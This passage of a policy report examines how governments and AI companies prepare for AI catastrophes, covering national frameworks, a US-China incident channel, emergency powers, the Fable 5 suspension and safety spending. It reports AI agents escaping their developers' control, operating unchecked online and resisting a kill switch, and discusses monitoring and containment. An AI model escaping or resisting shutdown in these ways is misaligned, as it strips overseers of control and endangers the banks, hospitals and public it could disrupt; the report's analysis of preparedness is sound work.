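The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By September 2026 the government hadn't introduced a frontier AI bill. The UK has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, but no law obliges anyone to act on its results.

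### China, South Korea and India

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, is more explicit about loss of control than the American Action Plan. It adds a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It warns that AI could help people obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might escape human control. It recommends that people keep ultimate control and have ways to halt a system in an extreme situation.

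The framework is still guidance. It mainly lists what developers, service providers and users should do, and sets no deadlines. Since January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has also committed the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI, in equally general terms. Beijing can impose binding rules on companies quickly, so a vague national document may understate what officials could do, and it gives outsiders little way to check what they actually do.

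South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It imposes duties on companies, requires the science ministry to write a national AI plan every three years, and gives a legal basis for an AI safety institute to protect people's lives and property. The recurring legal deadline is stronger than anything in the American strategy. But the law doesn't require the plan to include a response to a catastrophe, so a plan only about chips and training courses could satisfy it.

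India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among six kinds of risk. They recommend a coordinating group of officials, a database of AI incidents and a role for the country's safety institute. They also conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law at present.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

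The summer's incidents make it easy to see why a channel would be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. American officials could call early and share technical details that help to stop the intrusion. This wouldn't prove that it was an accident, but an attacker would have little reason to share such details. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

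The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks how the two governments define an incident and "who sits at each end". These questions test whether the arrangement has a defined trigger and a decision-maker. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash would need different officials on the line. No public answer had emerged by the end of November.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His words, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), leave the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous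 for "major military actions". A drone that shoots down another drone on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but much clearer commitment.

China's account is also general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. In its summary, China pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the US opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

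For now the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Xi they would "never have a problem" as long as both were in charge. Three days before the meeting, Trump's Commerce Department had tightened controls on Chinese access to American AI chips. A channel is most useful when relations are bad, so it needs staff and procedures that would stay in place if the leaders quarrel.

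The table applies the six tests to one example of each kind of document.

| Test | Strategy: US AI Action Plan | Register: UK National Risk Register | Institute: UK AI Security Institute | Agreement: White House accord | Channel: US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None for most actions | No scored scenario for AI out of control | A company grants access to a model | A company trains or deploys a frontier model | An "incident", with no public definition |
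| Action | Mostly recommendations | General preparation | Test and advise | Controls and audits by companies | Communicate |
| Decision-maker | Various agencies | No clear owner for this danger | The institute, without power over releases | Company boards | Unknown |
| Resources | Left to agencies | Left to departments | Staff and a budget | Companies provide them | Unknown |
| Date | Few | Periodic updates | Often before release | December 2026 and January 2027 | None public |
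| Outside check | The public can read the plan | The public can read the register | Some published findings | An auditor each company hires | None public |

The testing institute does best, largely because it is already a working organisation. But it can only warn others of a danger, and none of the other four documents clearly specifies who would then have to act.

### Why governments hold back

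The American administration argues that the private sector leads the world in AI and that government should work with it. It also believes that faster deployment makes the country safer, because defenders need the best tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. A rule that delayed a model by a month would delay the model's dangers, but it would also delay medical research and repairs to vulnerable software.

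Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a rule delays benefits in a way that costs the economy $5 billion a year, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than

5 / 1,000 = 0.5 percentage points.

Officials should adopt the rule if they think it would cut the chance from 2% to 1%, but not if they think the cut would be from 0.4% to 0.2%. Nobody can measure these chances well, so two careful governments could reach opposite decisions.

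Rivalry with China adds to the case, because if American rules slow American companies while Chinese ones continue, the most capable systems could end up under a government that Washington trusts less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and without one neither side can count on the other to slow down. Like the companies' argument against pausing alone, this argument does not apply to a joint and verifiable restriction.

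Defenders of voluntary standards also argue that companies know their models better than legislators do and can agree on rules sooner. The accord's first deadlines came about nine weeks after the leaders signed it, while Congress has been working on bills since July. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios prefers regulation sector by sector. Medical regulators understand hospitals better than a general AI agency would, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that escapes during training, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

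Critics reply that voluntary promises have a poor record, including the ones that companies made at Seoul and earlier to the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. Voluntary agreements also do not bind a company that declines to sign. The critics are probably right about the most dangerous models, where one careless developer could cause a disaster. Their case is weaker for detailed technical rules, which quickly go out of date.

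The reasons for restraint all concern rules for companies. They hardly apply to a government's own preparations, which don't delay products or give rivals an advantage. In the earlier example, a staffed hotline and regular exercises that cost $10 million a year would be worth the money even if they lowered the yearly chance of disaster by only one in 100,000. Rivalry makes such preparations more valuable, because a misunderstanding between rivals is more dangerous than one between allies. A government can therefore oppose licensing for AI companies without contradiction and still owe the public a plan for what it would do itself.

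| Country | Document or body | Catastrophic risks named | Action committed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Evaluations and research, mostly as recommendations | Adopted |
| | NSPM-11, June 2026 | Loss of control over the government's own systems, indirectly | Update the autonomous weapons directive, with yearly reviews | Adopted; completion unconfirmed |
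| | Order of June 2026 and review framework | Cyberattack, and national security risks in general | Test models that companies volunteer, for up to 30 days | Agreed in August; unpublished |
| | White House accord (also called the Joint Commitment) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack systems | Controls and audits by companies; none by the state | Signed; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
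| | Super Intelligence Force | No published list | Consultation and coordination | Created October 2026 |
| | House amendment on AGI, June 2026 | Crises caused by AGI | Wargames and response plans | Proposed; outcome unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control | Test models and advise government | Operating, with no power over releases |
| | National Risk Register and chronic risks analysis | AI as a long-term pressure | General preparation | Published |
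| | Frontier AI bill | – | – | Promised in 2024; not introduced by September 2026 |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Weapons, loss of control | Guidance, mainly for companies and users | Published September 2025; not binding |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Risks to life and property in general | A national AI plan every three years | In force since January 2026 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Loss of control | Recommended coordinating group and incident database | Published November 2025; not binding |
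| US and China | AI incident channel and dialogue | AI incidents, with no public definition | Communicate about incidents and exchange views on risk | Agreed September 2026; operation unconfirmed |

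## Emergency plans for an AI disaster

Most of the plans discussed so far concentrate on preventing a disaster, through thresholds, evaluations and pause commitments. An emergency plan sets out how to limit the losses if those measures fail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares prevention to building codes and emergency response to fire escapes, and it concentrates on prevention.

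Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that research on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also treat loss of control as a matter of degree. An emergency plan can help people regain control only where that is still possible. If control is gone for good, only earlier work to limit what an AI system can attack would make a difference.

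### From detection to recovery

Detecting a disaster falls mostly to developers, who test their models and monitor their own systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that independent evaluators do little to validate this work. There is also no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Open models are also hard to monitor, because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

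The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. Level 0 means no one has seen signs of loss of control. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings pointing to the same problem. A shared scale would at least let a company and a ministry describe an event in the same terms. But the Hugging Face breach would be hard to place, because it started in an evaluation and ended in another company's systems. Somebody would need the authority to settle such cases quickly.

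Notification is the part of an emergency plan that the law covers most, with Californian and European deadlines for incident reports. Zhang and colleagues point out that under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early. These reports go to officials, but the banks or hospitals that might be hit next need a warning even more urgently, and the AI laws don't appear to require developers to warn them.

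The least settled stage is deciding whether to treat an incident as an emergency. A company's executives can stop their own model, but Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger a wider emergency response, so each official can reasonably wait for another to act first. RAND has shown that people can rehearse the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as a committee of the president's most senior security officials and recommended a national response, though this isn't evidence that the real committee has practised.

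The developer can begin containment by shutting down the systems it runs, but an escaped system might also use computers that belong to other people, possibly in other countries. Somani and colleagues consider ordinary cybersecurity measures essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A company may also fail to stop its own agent. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that paused testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

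Recovery would fall mainly to the banks, power companies and hospitals that had lost service. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which makes resilience a core part of a national AI strategy. A recovery plan also has to settle who decides whether the model responsible is safe to switch back on. The frameworks leave that decision to the company, even though it would have just lost control of the model.

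*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American government's readiness, draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning for ways to prepare for a disaster without precedent. Experts in those fields prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. Their telephone lists, chains of command and exercises are sensible to copy, but it is riskier to copy their assumptions about how fast a danger spreads or whether it responds to what rescuers do. The electricity companies that Lee Clarke studied made this mistake when they modelled nuclear accidents on storms.

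### Governments whose plans name AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is the clearest published example of an emergency plan that covers AI. It lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

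In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers the same four phases as the national law on emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies that provide AI services are to prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards.

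The guide is a recommendation and covers many ordinary problems as well as AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped, and say its current rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophe. China therefore probably doesn't have a plan for an AI catastrophe yet, though it has a framework into which one would fit.

It is unconfirmed whether the emergency plans of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the American federal government or the American states mention AI. General plans for cyberattacks or power cuts would cover some AI disasters even if they don't mention it. The British risk register treats AI mainly as a long-term risk, which suggests that the register isn't a good model for planning for a sudden crisis. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports but is required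 to do very little in response. A House amendment of June 2026 would require plans for a crisis caused by AGI, which suggests that its sponsors weren't satisfied with existing federal plans.

Any of these governments may have a classified plan. Such a plan could be enough for the officials who have read it, but it would be much less useful to a bank or cloud computing company that doesn't know it has a role.

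### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government ordered an emergency stop in 2026, though no catastrophe was under way. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for all customers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

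The legal basis was thin. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule on military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

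Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as one. A user in Paris who sends a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on enough of the answers, which comes close to taking the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is strained because the same rules exempt a form of software that people can also reverse-engineer with effort. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

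Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. The letter contained no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known and within the ability of other public models to find. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the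 danger was serious.

The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Customers had access to both models again from 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with pledging to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. NDTV Profit notes that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal.

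No published plan appears to have guided any of this. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked about the rules, he cited the voluntary executive order of 2 June.

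As a rehearsal, the episode still showed that the US government could get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours, at least from a company that chose to comply at once. But the order, as Anthropic described it, let the company's American staff keep using the models, so it would not have stopped agents escaping from an internal test. It also cut off American customers, who were not its target. Mondaq advised companies to check whether Fable 5 was running inside their own tools, because those tools could stop working. If hospitals or banks come to rely on one model, an emergency order against it could disrupt their services and cause another emergency.

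### Who may declare an AI emergency

Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter". Kessler seemed fairly comfortable with this, telling the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't volunteer their models for testing. This improvised power affected a second company later in June, when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

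A commentary from the Cato Institute makes the case for limits, mainly with state governors in mind. Many state emergency laws date from a time when legislators were thinking of floods and enemy attacks. They often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property. Cato proposes three kinds of limit:

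- Trigger: objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough.
- Approval: the declaration lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short time, such as 14 days.
- Duration and scope: a fixed end date, a new vote and new evidence for each renewal, and a list of powers that leaves out the most sweeping ones.

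Cato's main evidence comes from the pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless legislators extend them. Both limits came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan.

Supporters of faster action cite the summer's breaches. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) stresses that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, argues that policymakers need to be able to respond quickly because the scenarios are so uncertain. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. Judges can rule within hours when they have to, but they would need evidence that might not exist yet.

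Invented numbers show why waiting for proof is a mistake in the first hours. Suppose a model may be behind an attack that does $2 billion of damage a day, and switching it off would cost its customers $100 million a day. If *p* is the probability that the model is responsible, officials should switch it off when

2,000*p* > 100,

which means when *p* is above 5%. If copies elsewhere would keep doing half the damage, the bar rises to 10%. After a week of investigation the same rule might favour switching the model back on, because *p* may have fallen to 2%. So the bar for a short stop should be low, and the review should come soon and be strict.

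Cato's proposal nearly fits this. It expressly allows a governor to respond in the first hours of a crisis, and two weeks of unratified power would have covered most of the June suspension. However, Cato wants verifiable findings before a governor invokes the powers, and an independent body is unlikely to have any in the first hours unless its experts are already on call. A legislature could solve this by setting a lower standard for a stop of, say, three days and applying Cato's standard to anything longer. It would also have to be careful about which powers to remove, because without any power over private property, a governor might have no way to close a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate.

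Some people oppose a compulsory off switch altogether, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). An enemy can try to seize a switch that the government can use, but that is a better reason to guard the switch closely than to have none. The larger problem is that a switch works only on systems that somebody still controls.

### What the companies rehearse

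In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic event and the public and political revolt that would follow. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, according to Ya Libnan's republication of the story, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

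OpenAI replied that it "conducts preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware points out that businesses often run such exercises, and a company that never did would deserve more criticism. But the emphasis is odd. Axios found that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that legislators would turn to after a disaster. That may lead to better laws, but it would not help restore electricity. Engineers at the same companies may well practise containment separately, without telling journalists.

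OpenAI also didn't say whether anyone from a bank, a power company or the government takes part, or whether it changes anything afterwards, so its reply doesn't show that it has a rehearsed plan.

Frameworks contain some commitments on incidents, such as NVIDIA's promise to run safety drills. In China, seventeen companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek pledged in December 2024 to set up ways of managing vulnerabilities and to fix them promptly. But Somani and colleagues found that published frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, the step at which engineers refer a problem to the chief executive or the state. They recommend well-defined escalation procedures and regular training. Such a procedure could have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June, when they received a warning about the company's agents.

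### A payments outage, hour by hour

In the following invented case, AI agents disrupt payments in several countries. "Unassigned" means that the AI laws, plans and agreements described so far don't publicly give anyone the job. Banking regulators or a confidential plan might cover some of these jobs.

| Hour | What happens | Who could act | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Card payments and bank transfers begin to fail | Banks and payment companies | Assigned: each firm restores its own systems |
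| 2 | Two banks find signs that AI agents are involved | The banks and national cybersecurity agencies | Unassigned: declaring an AI emergency |
| 4 | The agents could belong to any of several developers | Each developer can search its own records | Unassigned: making all of them search and answer at once |
| 6 | One developer finds that its model is probably responsible. Other banks use the same model to check for fraud | The developer's chief executive | Partly assigned: the company can stop the model, but no common threshold tells it when it must |
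| 9 | The developer shuts down its systems, but copies are running on computers it doesn't control | The owners of those computers | Unassigned: ordering owners in several countries to act |
| 12 | A foreign government suspects a deliberate attack | Diplomats, through an incident channel if one is working | Unassigned in public: taking the call |
| 18 | Shops refuse cards, and rumours spread that people have lost their savings | Central banks, ministers and the developer | Unassigned: giving the public one reliable account |
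| 40 | Payments work again | The developer and its regulators | Unassigned: deciding whether the model may restart |

The developer could meet every reporting deadline without helping anybody. It learns of its role at hour 6, and even if lives were at imminent risk, California would give it 24 hours to report, until hour 30. The European code's two-day deadline would fall at hour 54, after payments had resumed. Zhang and colleagues quote that deadline as covering "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", so a temporary outage might not count.

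Hour 6 would probably be the hardest for the company. If it stops the model immediately, banks that are still working lose their fraud checks, and criminals may take advantage. If it delays the shutdown to warn those banks, the agents have longer to do damage. The company could agree with the banks beforehand on how much notice they need and what they would use in place of the model.

The gap at hour 4 is the easiest to close. As a drill, a government could phone every frontier developer one evening, ask each one whether its AI agents were involved in an invented incident, and time the answers.

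## Comparing stated concern with action

A government could run that telephone drill in one evening, at almost no cost. When institutions warn of catastrophe but skip precautions this cheap, people wonder whether they believe their own warnings. Answering that question requires measuring how worried an institution says it is and how much it does, and finding a way to compare the two.

### Statements and probabilities

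In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Their signatures don't show how worried they were, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. The Bletchley Declaration is even weaker evidence of any one government's concern, because 28 governments had to agree on the wording. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay is more useful because he named steps that people could later check.

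Public statements can also understate concern. In July 2026, David Krueger, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown but complained that they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk was.

A stated probability of catastrophe means little without a defined event and a deadline. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. But when Amodei gave the 25% figure in September 2025, he was talking about things going "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that included severe misuse and the destabilisation of society as well as existential threats. Someone could consistently put the chance of any of these outcomes at 25% and the chance of extinction at 5%.

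Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did give a deadline. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports his estimate of a greater than 10% probability that AI could kill humans, presumably all of them, within the next decade. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

a year. Nobody can convert Amodei's figure in this way, because he set no date. And Hubinger's estimate is his own, not Anthropic's.

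### Anthropic's prospectus and the headlines

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes the risks of investing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, drew headlines about the end of humanity, some of which exaggerated what the filing said.

Risks of every kind, including the loss of key staff, take up 93 of the 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's SEC filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Tom's Hardware wrongly reported that Anthropic had given nearly a third of the filing to existential risk. According to a subheading in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says its products could pose an existential risk. The sentence that ABC News quotes from the filing is more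 guarded. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose such risks if developers didn't use appropriate safeguards, and it didn't limit the concern to its own products.

The long risk section isn't much evidence of concern either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's section is still long compared with that of SpaceX, which owns xAI and gave risk factors 38 of 277 pages, or 14%. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, read the filing closely and thinks it plays down the danger. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.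 So the press may have overstated what Anthropic told investors, and Anthropic's leaders may believe the danger is greater than the filing suggests.

An interview and a prospectus are different kinds of evidence. An executive who names a probability in an interview gives a personal view, chooses the wording and faces no legal penalty for a careless estimate. He may also want to sound responsible or make his product sound powerful. Lawyers write a prospectus to protect the company from investors, who can sue if they lose money and the company left out a material risk. A warning is easy to add and doesn't have to include a probability.

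Suppose lawyers would include a warning about catastrophe 95% of the time if the company's leaders thought one likely, and 80% of the time if they thought it unlikely. A reader who began at 50% would, after seeing the warning, believe that the leaders were worried with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The warning is weak evidence, but Anthropic's statements about what has already happened deserve more weight because it could face legal claims if they were false. It told investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have got around its safeguards. A company trying to sell shares has little reason to invent either admission.

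### What the precautions cost

Actions are better evidence of belief than words when they require a sacrifice, so the natural way to measure them is by the size of that sacrifice. One possible measure is the number of staff assigned to the work. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in November 2025. That would be about 300 people if teams averaged 5 members and 900 if they averaged 15, and some of them would be studying employment rather than catastrophe.

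Computing power is a better measure. Anthropic found that 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among the work Anthropic counted as safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the figures as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources, which is too broad because they exclude the computing that serves customers.

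Anthropic considers its figure conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that the company classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. One week is also a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week.

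Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, but a rough estimate is possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, and the figure would be $6.57 billion if free access for users cost nothing. The low and high rows below also halve and double the safety share, to allow for an unusual week and for work that serves two purposes.

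| Estimate | Research computing | Safety share | Safety computing | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5.93 billion | 3% | $0.18 billion | 1.1% |
| Middle | $5.93 billion | 6% | $0.36 billion | 2.2% |
| High | $6.57 billion | 12% | $0.79 billion | 4.8% |

These totals exclude salaries. Even so, Anthropic probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on safety computing in six months, and several times more on making its models more capable.

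The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring also needs careful interpretation, because it applies only to the work that the company monitors. If that work takes 100 units and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or about a sixth of the total, not the fifth that Constantin gives. If the monitored work were a quarter of everything OpenAI runs, monitoring would add only 5% to the company's total. If engineers halved the overhead of the same monitoring, OpenAI would look less concerned while being just as careful.

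Outsiders can't check any of these shares yet. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job by purpose and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra audits could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, outsiders could verify a drop from 66% to 20% but not a claim that safety gets 6%.

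Public money is scarcer. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The taskforce's remit then included helping Britain adopt AI as well as making it safe. According to Tom's Hardware, big technology companies have already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. The two figures cover different periods, but the British sum is about 0.01% of that spending, and a budget ten times larger would be only about 0.1%.

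Future investment is hard to total even for one company. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, while a later press estimate came to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the larger figure includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen, and that Anthropic redacted the total in the filing. This makes any ratio of safety spending to total investment uncertain too.

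Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million pledge from Anthropic for work on economic disruption. That equals about two days of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business for computing from December. The pledge counts here as neither stated concern nor action on catastrophic risk, because job losses are a different concern from mass death.

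Lobbying is cheap by comparison and may reveal more. The positions a company takes are more informative than its total spending, which doesn't distinguish $1 million spent supporting a bill from $1 million spent fighting it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the reassuring public messages of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. That judgement rests on evidence up to June 2026, before OpenAI asked California to widen its rules. Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported several state transparency laws and that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient". It has since shown legislators a draft bill that would override parts of those laws.

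### Three ways to compare them

Stated concern and action have no common unit, because concern is expressed in words and probabilities and action is measured in dollars, staff and laws. For example, nobody can say that a 10% chance of catastrophe equals a 6% share of research computing. There are three ways around this problem, each with its own weakness.

#### A checklist in the speaker's own words

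An observer can list the actions that an institution called necessary and check which happened. This avoids arguing about how dangerous AI is, because the institution has set the standard.

| Speaker | Action it called for | Could it act alone? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators with access like that of staff | Yes | METR began in October |
| Amodei | Industry-wide limits on the pace of progress | No | No agreement |
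| Anthropic | Governments do more than require transparency | No, but it can lobby | Draft federal bill, not law |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of its most capable training runs | Yes | Mandatory since August |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with "employee-like access" | Yes | Partly, with limits set for each assessment |
| OpenAI | A rewritten Preparedness Framework | Yes | Not published |
| British Labour Party | Binding rules for the most powerful models | Yes, once in government | No bill by September |

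The companies did better on measures they could take alone than on those that needed cooperation from others. This may only be because evaluators and monitoring are easier to arrange than an agreement between rivals. The table also counts a monitoring system and a possible limit on the whole industry as one item each, although they are hardly equal in importance.

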